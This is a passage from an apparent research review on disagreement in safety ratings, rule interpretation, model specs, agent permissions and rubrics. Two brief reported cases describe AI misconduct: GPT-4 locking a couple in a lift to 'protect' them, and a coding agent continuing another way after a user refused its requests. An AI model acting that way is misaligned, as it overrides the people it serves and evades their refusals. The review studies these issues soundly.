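Women agreed with men slightly more than they agreed with one another, and the generations hardly differed. Patterns were stronger when race and gender were combined. White men agreed with each other more than with everyone else, partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed with each other less than with everyone else. But each of these two groups had only nine members, so a few unusual people could have had a large effect.

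Which group agreed the most also depends on the measure. Latino annotators agreed with one another the most by Krippendorff's alpha, but White annotators agreed the most when Aroyo and colleagues counted the share of each group that chose its most popular verdict.

Groups whose average scores differ only slightly can still disagree sharply about particular outputs. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that the first five usually judged unsafe and the others usually judged safe. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, they found 24 to 28 such images (about 6%) for each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups.

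Oesterling and colleagues found conversations in DICES-350 that different groups of annotators tended to judge differently. In one, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to judge this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education tended to judge this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less tended to judge it safe.

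The wording of a question can affect ratings more than who answers it. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also examined ratings of AI-generated images. When asked how harmful an image was to them, Latino annotators gave an average score of 0.81 and White annotators gave 0.70. When asked how harmful others would find it, they gave averages of 1.20 and 1.04. Changing the question raised each group's average by more than three times the original gap between the groups.

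### When disagreement cancels out

Disagreement largely cancelled out in the MultiPref ranking, but it does not when one group is consistently stricter than another. In-house safety experts also judged the DICES-350 conversations, and they disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of them. The experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority considered them safe, and 4% safe when the majority considered them unsafe, so they judged about 91 more of the 350 conversations unsafe than the majority did.

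An average is also little reassurance to anyone who relies on individual verdicts. A safety filter has to judge each reply, and blocking a harmless one does not make up for letting a harmful one through. Developers often test AI judges by comparing their individual verdicts with people's, so the result depends partly on which people they hired. Jha expects reward models to be affected too, because they learn from individual comparisons, but did not test this.

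Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges matched people's average ratings less well on answers that divided people. Some of this drop may be statistical, because average ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale when opinion is split, where small errors can easily change their order. But an average also hides the kind of split that the Opposition Index detects.

A majority vote can remove a minority's objection. Suppose a fifth of users find a reply unacceptable. A random panel of five would vote to forbid it about 6% of the time, and a panel of 101 would almost never do so. Adding annotators makes the verdict a more reliable measure of majority opinion, but it also makes the minority's objection less likely to affect the verdict. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES-350 considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority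 had judged safe. A model trained only on the majority's verdicts would learn to treat those replies as acceptable.

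## Do people given the same written rule turn it into the same constraint?

Writing a rule down removes less of this disagreement than one might expect, even though everyone then works from the same text. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people turned an existing law into a computer program. A program has to produce a decision in every case, so differences in how people read the law show up in the results. These experiments also keep the rule fixed, whereas people who write their own rules may want different things.

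### One speed limit, 52 programs

People can turn even a rule as clear as a speed limit into very different constraints. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues had 52 programmers automate the enforcement of one. As Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes, each programmer worked alone to write a program that compared sensor readings of a car's speed over an hour-long commute with the limit and issued mock tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

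Two choices can produce most of that range. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second in a 30 mph zone and records 29, 31, 32, 31, 30, 33, 42, 44, 41, 32, 29 and 31. The number of tickets depends on how much speeding the program tolerates and on whether it treats consecutive readings as one offence:

| | One ticket per reading | One ticket per unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | 9 | 3 |
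| Tolerance of 10 mph | 3 | 1 |
| Tolerance of 15 mph | 0 | 0 |

Programmers also make smaller choices, such as whether to ignore dips in speed that last a single second, which would turn the three stretches into one. If a program issues a ticket for each reading, a sensor that takes readings twice as often will roughly double the number of tickets for the same driving. Lawmakers had little reason to settle these details, because a police officer with a speed gun can't follow a car continuously.

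Most police officers also use their discretion and allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), and some of the programmers found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. One practical reason for leniency is that hills can push a car over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it, as happened in the experiment. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that lawmakers wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be lenient. If so, a program that follows the text exactly enforces a stricter rule than they intended.

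Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could secretly add an exemption for herself.

Part of the spread came from differences in the instructions. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. According to Ars Technica, the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The full range of tickets may therefore exaggerate how differently people would read a single instruction.

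The same choices arise when someone tells an AI agent to spend no more than £50 without asking. Five purchases of £20 in one afternoon are allowed if the limit applies to each purchase, but they break the rule if it applies to the total, and the rule doesn't specify which. Shay and colleagues concluded that someone with the authority to make rules should decide such details, rather than whoever writes the code.

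### Agreeing on terms first

Agreeing on key terms before starting might reduce disagreement. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tried this with three legally trained research assistants, who converted parts of Australia's Copyright Act into if–then rules that a computer could run. A rule could create a permission, prohibition, obligation or exemption, and other rules could override it.

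In the first week, the three coders worked separately on exceptions that let people use copyrighted work for research, criticism, parody or news reporting. Their code was 4.27% similar on average. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and drafted a shared list of terms for the code. They then worked separately again, with the list to refer to, and average similarity rose to 57.64%.

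Other things besides the meeting changed in the second week. The coders worked on different provisions, which define copyright and its infringement, because the researchers did not want them to become too familiar with the text. Those provisions may have been easier to encode in the same way. The coders also had a week's practice by then. With three coders, there were only three pairs to compare.

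Two programs' code can also differ more or less than their legal results do. If one coder names a condition "use_for_study" and another names it "purpose_is_research_or_study", their code looks different, but both programs might permit exactly the same uses. A shared list of terms removes this kind of mismatch without changing anyone's view of the law. Two other programs might use identical terms and differ only in whether a user has to meet both of two conditions or just one. Their code would look almost the same, but they would give opposite results for many uses. The 4.27% therefore probably overstates how differently the coders understood the law, and the 57.64% doesn't measure how often their programs would have agreed about a real case.

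Witt and colleagues found that the coders still had to choose between interpretations after they had settled the technical conventions. Some sentences had more than one grammatical structure, some lists gave only examples, and some provisions overlapped. Coders can resolve many of these problems by consulting definitions and court decisions. Other problems depend on facts that nobody knows until a case arises, so coders can't settle them beforehand.

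### When people share the same mistake

People can also agree on a reading and all be wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool to tell members of the public how the law applied to them. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert, which many scholars had recommended but nobody had properly tested. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of work, including the teams' screens and conversations.

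Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to make the law stricter than it is. Adding a legal expert did not solve either problem. The two members of a mixed team approached the statute differently and had no good way to combine their approaches. Escher and colleagues link this to the members' training, since computer scientists learn to reason within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers also learn to weigh the circumstances around a rule. The participants did not notice the errors in their tools, and many, especially the computer scientists, were overconfident in them.

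The legal experts were only six law students, and an experienced bankruptcy lawyer might have helped more. But Escher and colleagues point out that real legal software often comes from people who work to short deadlines and aren't trained in both law and programming.

Escher's early account of the project in *Cod(e)ifying The Law* reported considerable variation in how people understood and encoded the statute. The final study also found that the errors leaned in one direction. Measures of disagreement would miss this, just as they can miss a shift that many raters share. Detecting it requires comparing the programs with what the rule's author intended or with how a court would decide.

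Errors like these can do great harm once a program applies them to everyone. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched government data to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Its code contained legal errors, and the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. Witt and colleagues put the resulting settlement at more than A$1.8 billion.

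### How models read rules written for AI

Programmers don't turn most written rules for AI models into code. Developers often use other models to judge whether a model's answers comply with the rules, and they can then train the model on those judgments. How models interpret rules therefore matters, but it is only indirect evidence of how people interpret them.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full OpenAI Model Spec and had each model judge whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. The researchers had designed the original requests to bring two values into conflict. One request demanded a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve its IT costs.

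Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. The average is 72%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.42.

Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, and o3 flagged 35.5%. The figures imply that Claude flagged about 1,130 responses that o3 accepted, while o3 flagged about 500 that Claude accepted. So Claude was not simply stricter, and making it more lenient across the board would not have made the two agree.

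Some of the disputes were about how broadly to read a word. A parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the response provided one. o3 found this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. In another case, Gemini and Claude applied different rules from the same document. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini accepted the refusal under a principle that lets a model push back when a request is against the user's interests. Claude considered it a violation because another part of the document allows models to transform material that users supply.

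The number of violations a developer finds can depend heavily on how it combines such verdicts. Zhang and colleagues looked at requests on which five OpenAI models had behaved most differently. When a response counted as a violation only if at least two of the three judges objected, all five models committed violations on 9.7% of these requests. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

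The document leaves some behaviour open even when the judges are unanimous. When a user asked how to make a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges passed all of these responses, so the document did not determine which kind of answer a user would get.

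Ordinary requests would probably produce fewer disputes than these deliberately difficult ones. The judges date from 2025, and OpenAI has since reorganised the document. Zhang and colleagues read the disputes and concluded that most came from differences in interpretation rather than oversights, but they did not ask a panel of people to judge the same responses.

### Narrowing what a rule can mean

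The same model can interpret one rule in two ways within a single conversation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which GPT-4 was asked to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm. GPT-4 was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in the lift to protect them. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there was now likely to do more harm than good.

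He and colleagues measure this kind of ambiguity by having several judges decide whether a response complies with a rule and calculating the entropy of their verdicts. If a share p of the judges say it complies, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). With five judges, it is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. The rule's score is the average entropy over many responses.

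The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and used five other models as judges. They tested the rules on real conversations between users and a chatbot. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of conversations.

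Many of these splits may have concerned whether the rule applied at all. A pancake recipe doesn't obviously express a desire for humanity's benefit, but it doesn't express the opposite either, so two judges who understood the rule the same way could reasonably disagree about whether the recipe complies.

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. In the first, they left the rule unchanged and told every judge how to interpret it. They wrote 12 sets of instructions based on principles that courts use, such as keeping closely to the text or reading it in light of its purpose. Giving every judge the same instructions usually reduced disagreement on the five rules that had divided them most. Almost any of the 12 sets helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about benefiting humanity.

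Without such guidance, the judges tended to read rules broadly, but most of them read a rule about being ethical and avoiding racism and other harms more narrowly. An operator who gives no guidance therefore gets the model's default reading of that rule.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged responses against each wording 12 times, once under each set of instructions. The researchers kept wordings that reduced the entropy. A requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty became a requirement not to "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

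That rewrite also changed the constraint. The original wording could be read as requiring a response to oppose torture, while the new wording only requires it not to promote torture, so the pancake recipe clearly satisfies the new rule. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each rewrite that the researchers selected, most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. People had no other role in judging the rules. He and colleagues accept that making judges more consistent doesn't guarantee that they follow the rule writer's intention. An operator who wanted models to speak out against cruelty would get a rule that is applied more consistently but doesn't require models to do so.

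### Do people disagree about the same rules as models?

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (October 2026), Dong, Thorburn and colleagues compared models directly with people. Their measure, DELTA, applies a policy to a set of specific cases. For each case, every rater says whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. An answer of permitted but not prohibited scores 1, the reverse scores 0, and neither scores 0.5. If the average score is x, disagreement about the case is 4x(1 − x), which runs from 0 to 1. With 30 raters, a split of 27 to 3 gives 0.36 and an even split gives 1. The policy's score is the average disagreement across all the cases.

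Asking both questions helps with the pancake problem. For example, the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course, but it doesn't clearly permit it either. If every rater answers no to both questions, disagreement is 1, the same as if half of them were sure the rule allowed it and half were sure it did not. The formula splits the score exactly into a part from raters who cannot tell what the rule implies and a part from raters who reach different conclusions. A clearer rule might satisfy everyone in the first situation, but in the second it would have to contradict some raters' reading.

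To compare a model with people, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech about harm or violence. Some were platitudes about a welcoming environment, and others were precise rules modelled on the American legal test for incitement. The researchers recruited US adults, divided evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, to apply the policies to 20 cases based on real campus controversies. Thirty people judged each policy. The researchers then had a model play a range of people with a stake in campus speech and answer the same questions.

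Policies that divided the simulated raters also tended to divide people, with a rank correlation of 0.48. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the simulation would identify the more divisive of two policies about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for a guess. Asking a model to rate how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker correlation, so trying a rule on specific cases seems to predict disagreement better than asking a model for its general impression.

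The correlation concerns only which policies are more divisive. Models and people may still disagree at different rates, so the kappa of 0.42 for OpenAI's Model Spec can't be used to estimate how much human readers agree. The test also covered a single, politically charged subject. Some people may have read a policy as permitting the speech they sympathised with, which would be disagreement about the cases more than the wording.

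Disputes over money also provide some evidence. Dong and colleagues cite Hall and Paschal (2026), who had a model score the clarity of contracts in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the wording determines who gets paid. When one contract in a pair had later led to a dispute and the other had not, the scores identified the disputed one about 75% of the time. The scoring rubric was specific to these contracts and would need rewriting for other kinds of rule.

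Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups, although lawyers often defend vague wording as a way to help people with different views accept the same text. The study covered public discussions about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, and used simulated raters to score each proposal's ambiguity. In a separate British experiment, an AI system drafted statements for groups that disagreed about political questions. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more were neutral or only slightly in favour. The share who disagreed hardly changed.

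## How differently do people set an AI agent's permissions?

Someone who sets permissions for their own AI agent isn't interpreting another person's rule. They decide for themselves what the agent may do.

Yan's experiment shows most directly how much those decisions differ, because all 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions. The participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them. Each participant used one of three permission designs. In the first, 34 people each decided whether to allow or refuse every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions, and 44 people each decided on the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. In the third, 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began, and the assistant asked about an action only if their rule told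 it to.

The table gives the number of people who approved each of the seven actions, out of those who had to decide:

| Action beyond the task | Person decided everything | Model screened first | Person's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
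| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |

People in the first group allowed 94% of the necessary actions, so two people picked at random would give different answers at most about 11% of the time. They agreed much less about the rest. Twelve let the assistant read private messages and 22 refused, so two people would differ about 47% of the time (2 × 12 × 22 / (34 × 33)). For the airport call, which 30 allowed, the figure is 21%. Across all seven actions, two people would differ on about three.

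Krippendorff's alpha for those seven actions is only about 0.15. In a separate part of the project, three annotators labelled what 120 software tools could do, such as spend money or delete something, and reached an alpha of 0.88. They judged different items and had written definitions, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to find it much easier to agree on what an action is than on whether to allow it.

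Michael and Roesner point out that many recent designs apply one security policy to every user of a product. A single policy for private messages would have overruled either the 12 or the 22.

Exactly 12 people allowed each of four quite different actions, but the totals don't show whether they were the same 12 each time. If they were, the group would consist of a permissive third and a cautious majority, and a single setting from strict to loose might describe everyone fairly well. Otherwise, each person would need several separate settings.

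### Rules written in advance

The 35 people who wrote standing rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". They disagreed most about accessing private information, for which 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". For each of the other three kinds, at least 29 of the 35 chose "ask".

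People who wrote rules approved actions beyond the task more often than the other groups did. When the assistant asked them about such an action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything and 46% in the group with a model screening first. They also had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Yan warns that this comparison is exploratory and covers only the actions that people's own rules had sent back to them. Those who most objected to an assistant reading their messages may have chosen "never", so they would not have been asked again.

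That kind of selection can't explain the whole gap. If we also count the actions that standing rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the actions beyond the task went ahead in the rule-writing group, against 40% in the group that decided everything. After adjustment for the action and its order, the gap was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants who joined late all went into the rule-writing group. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was 25 points, although only 16 of them wrote rules.

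The designs differed in several ways, including how often people had to decide, so the experiment can't show why the approval rates differed. It does suggest that the permissions people grant depend partly on how the system asks for them. If two operators use different products, some of the difference between their settings may come from the products.

### Sharing personal data

People's answers depend partly on what the data is and where it will go. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 203 Americans imagined training a future personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about requests such as planning a trip or filing taxes. For every piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it.

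On average, people chose "always" for 34% of the data and "never" for 11%. The rest, more than half, were provisional answers. "Always" was most common for entertainment, at 56%, and least common for finance, at 22%. Answers also varied within a domain. For travel, people chose "always" 44% of the time when the data went through a calendar, but only 18% when it came from cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans.

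People disagreed most about account credentials, employment details and driving licence numbers. The reported spread of answers on credentials implies a split of roughly 55 to 45, so two people would differ about half the time. For music listening history, they would differ about 3% of the time. Participants did not all see the same requests, which may explain some of the split over credentials.

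Some of the disagreement was about what the task required. The researchers included data that the assistant did not need and asked people to pick out the necessary data before setting permissions. People shared the unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it was not. Two people with the same attitude to privacy could therefore set different permissions because one of them misunderstood what a booking tool needs.

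*PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses these answers to test how well models can simulate people, describes the preferences as highly varied, with few items on which everyone agreed. The original paper puts more emphasis on similarity. Among pairs of people who saw the same requests, 70% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. Both descriptions can be true because people can agree about most data and still disagree about passports and passwords.

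Individuals often gave the same answer to similar requests. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything within entertainment, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices, but only 32% to 44% did for shopping, finance and travel. Nobody answered the same question twice, so these figures don't show how often people would contradict themselves.

### Predicting what a person would allow

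The researchers then built an assistant to predict each person's choices. They gave a language model the person's background, attitudes to AI and privacy, and some earlier choices, along with recommendations based on people who had chosen similarly. Its predictions were 66.9% accurate without any earlier choices and 77.7% accurate with choices from one to four earlier requests. The full model reached 85.1%.

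These figures are less impressive when compared with a program that simply shares everything. The test covered only "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of the 7,563 were "always", so that program would have been right 69% of the time. That is slightly more often than the model that knew a person's background but none of their choices. The full model made about half as many errors as the program, but it would still have shared 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

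The model did worst where people disagreed most. It was always right about fitness goals, for instance, but right only 59% of the time about payment details, which it usually withheld from tools that people had allowed to have them. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions, but that left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user. The test excluded the provisional answers, so it can't show how well a model would predict the decisions people wanted to make later.

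### People who use agents at work

Software developers have more experience with agents than almost anyone else, but they still disagree about which requests to allow beyond the safest ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of 107 practitioners said they were more willing to grant an agent access if it could only read. But 56.1% said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a computer, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. The rest would not necessarily allow deletion, since 69.2% of practitioners said they were less likely to.

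The practitioners also differed in how they handled permission requests. Asked which descriptions applied to them, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 22.4% said they refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. One interviewee complained that without blanket permission, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which made the agent pointless as a way to save time.

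In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Developers were most likely to give agents high autonomy in testing, where 53% did so and 12% supervised them closely. Planning was at the other extreme, with 13% letting an agent work independently.

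This helps explain the 12 permissive participants. The results imply a correlation of about 0.28 between a developer's ratings of any two activities, so whether someone lets an agent write tests unsupervised is only a weak guide to whether they would let it change a database. If developers differed only in how permissive they were overall, that trait would explain nearly all the variation, but it leaves 70.3% unexplained. The rest could come from people having their own pattern of limits or from inconsistent answers. The survey can't separate the two because each developer rated each activity only once.

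Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still be permissive about the actions they approve. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others.

### What people do with real agents

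Records from products in use show what people do when an agent can change real files, but companies publish only averages, and most of the products are for programmers.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have ranged from keeping every permission prompt to removing them all. By default, the agent used to ask before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and 62% had either turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

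The settings also depend on experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works, so their permission settings alone can make them look less careful than they are.

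Anthropic interprets the rise as trust growing gradually, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more permissive from the start. The 40% could also mean that four in ten experienced users always approve everything automatically, or that all of them do so 40% of the time. Users would have a lasting disagreement only in the first case.

This source of evidence is also becoming less informative. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default instead of prompts. Users can still choose another mode, but many will probably keep the default, so researchers will learn little from their settings about what they would have allowed.

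### Is "ask me" agreement?

More than four-fifths of Yan's rules were "ask", which meant that people wanted to decide each case themselves, but those who chose it did not always make the same decisions. All 31 people who chose "ask" for sending or publishing information approved the call to the airport, but they split almost evenly on the public post about travelling, which 15 approved and 16 refused.

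People also had different reasons for choosing "ask". Before writing their rules, participants responded to two examples of each kind of action, such as paying a small fee that a task required and buying an optional extra. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 53 came from people who had answered the two examples differently. For many of them, "ask" may have been a substitute for a narrower rule that the interface did not offer, such as "pay for what I requested but buy no extras". Another 51 came from people who had said "ask" both times and apparently wanted to be consulted. The remaining 10 came from people who had said "allow" both times or "never" both times, but still chose "ask" as their rule.

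Avoiding a firm rule was often sensible, because people didn't know which cases would come up. Participants set only six "never" rules for anything besides private information, and together these blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked two actions that went beyond the task and none that it required, but participants couldn't have known that in advance.

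Postponing a decision can also change it. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later had to decide about a matching action, and in 24 they approved it. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or given in to a request already in front of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises a similar doubt about approvals at work, which may reflect fatigue or a deadline more than a preference. A system that learned permissions from such approvals could allow what its user originally wanted to forbid.

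People who want an agent to check with them may still disagree about when it should. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred an agent that checked with them at points during a task, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. The meaning of a refusal can also be unclear. One practitioner refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals, since "no" could have meant "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all".

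When each person has their own agent, postponing disagreement does little harm, because the shop owner and the solicitor can each answer for their own inbox. If they shared an agent, a rule of "ask" wouldn't settle whose answer counted, and the agent might follow whichever of them was at the keyboard. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree in advance which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval and who checks the results.

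## How differently do people write criteria and objectives for the same task?

People who set permissions choose among a few options that someone else has defined. People who write their own criteria or objectives also decide what to include, how much each item matters and how to express it, so they have more ways to differ from one another and to write something they did not mean.

### What a good answer should do

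For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged AI answers to requests with no agreed best answer, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

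The 80% figure doesn't measure how much the participants agreed with one another. If it counts choices between two answers, two typical participants could have agreed on anywhere from 60% of the choices, if they departed from the Model Spec on different ones, to 100%, if they departed on the same ones. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Model Spec.

OpenAI responded to disagreements between its own rules and the participants as a group. In some cases, the behaviour people wanted already fitted the Model Spec's principles, and OpenAI could clarify ambiguous wording. In others, it would have had to change a principle. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It was less willing to change higher-authority rules. Its reviewers also considered risks that the survey did not cover, such as whether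 a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political persuasion.

OpenAI left disagreements among the participants themselves for future research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they wanted.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria from this survey in *CoVal*. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria on a scale from −10 to 10, where a negative number meant "avoid this", and could then write and rate their own. After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, an average of about 15 criteria and 17 participants per request.

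Some criteria for the same request conflicted. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the response should leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while under another it should include relevant Islamic context. In another request, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. One criterion called for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral, non-judgemental tone.

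Hitzig and colleagues don't report how often criteria conflicted, and their data would make this hard to calculate. Nobody else rated the criteria each participant wrote, so we can't know how many people would have opposed them. By contrast, participants in Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project involving Anthropic, could vote on one another's proposals.

### Merging the criteria

The researchers also made a shorter list of criteria for each request. With help from a language model, they merged criteria that made the same point, then kept up to four that had high average ratings and did not conflict. About 95% of the requests ended up with four.

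This process settled some disputes and dropped others. For the basic income question, some criteria required both sides of the argument, while another required a clear, one-sided stance. The short list requires both sides. For the manager's request, the short list includes neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone, so an answer could raise the objection or stay neutral without losing points.

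The full lists keep the conflicting criteria, but the scoring formula still weighs them against each other. For each criterion an answer meets, the formula adds the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 17 people give a criterion an average rating of 3, it adds about 6.1 points. If one person writes a criterion and is the only one to rate it, a rating of 10 adds 10 points. If nine people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it adds only about 1.2 points, so a criterion that sharply divides people counts about as little as one that hardly anyone cares about.

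To test the lists, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. The full and short lists ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, so dropping the conflicting criteria made little difference to which answers scored well. Each list matched the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of pairs, but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. However, the three answers to each request were the one the original participants had liked best and two rewrites of it, so they may rarely have differed on the disputed points.

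### Scoring the same work with different rubrics

Two people can agree on every fact about a piece of work and still score it differently. Suppose an assistant's reply to a complaint apologises but offers no refund. A rubric that weights the apology 3 and the refund 1 scores the reply at 75%, and one with the weights reversed scores it at 25%. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes errors in choosing criteria from errors in deciding whether the work meets them, and compares raw scores only between pieces of work graded with the same rubric.

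Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, measured how much of the agreement between AI judges comes from sharing a rubric. Three models, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored two AI systems' answers to a set of writing tasks. The table shows the average correlation between the judges' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| What the judges shared | First system's answers | Second system's answers |
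|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each wrote its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Five headings, with each judge's own criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Sharing just the five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) more than doubled the agreement. Sharing the full rubric as well made little further difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for rubrics written independently by the same method.

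More agreement did not always mean better judgement. One answer was a pitch to investors for a Chinese tutoring company whose business the government had banned in 2021. Using a standard checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3. When the judges had to set out relevant background knowledge and write their own rubrics, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of them had marked the pitch down for a serious problem.

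All the judges were models, so these correlations don't show how much human experts' rubrics would differ. But if a few headings have a similar effect on people, the six ready-made criteria in the CoVal survey may have made participants' own criteria more alike. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may have anchored people's responses.

### One goal, thirty reward functions

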